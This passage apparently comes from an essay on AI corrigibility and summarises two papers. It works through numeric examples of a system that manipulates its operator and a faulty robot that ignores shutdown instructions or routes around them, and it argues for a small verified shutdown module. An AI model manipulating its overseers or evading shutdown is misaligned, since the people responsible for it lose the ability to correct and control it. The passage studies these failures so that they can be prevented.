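Caution can protect a system from a false model if its belief set also contains the true one. *Human Control* describes a system that can manipulate an operator and then try to work out what the operator really wanted. The system has two models of how manipulation would distort the operator's requests. Manipulating the operator yields more than ⅔ if the system relies on the correct model and −⅔ if it relies on the wrong one. Obeying an unmanipulated operator yields ⅔ under both models. A system confident in one model manipulates the operator, but a maxmin system that considers both obeys.

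The belief set offers no such protection if it leaves out the truth. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* shows this with an example of a programming error. A robot can take a safe path worth 1 or a risky path worth either 2 or −50. The two values are equally likely, and only the person knows which is correct. One robot in ten has a sign error in its reward function, so it values the risky path at 2 or 54 and takes it whatever the person says.

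The −50 occurs in 5% of cases and contributes −2.5 to the average. The other 95% can contribute at most 1.9, so the person expects to lose from using the robot. An optional shutdown instruction doesn't help, because the faulty robot sees no reason to follow it. Ambiguity aversion wouldn't help either. Even if the faulty robot had no idea how likely each outcome was, it would value the risky path at 2 or more, which is more than the safe path or shutdown could offer.

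It does help to program the robot to shut down whenever someone tells it to, whatever it believes. The person can then tell it to take the safe path, and shut it down if it takes the risky one. This yields 1 with a working robot and 0 with a faulty one, or 0.9 on average. But if the faulty robot finds a route that avoids the point where the instruction works, the expected loss returns. The paper therefore argues that designers should look for systems that obey shutdown commands as long as one small, verified module works, even if the rest of the robot's beliefs and goals are wrong.
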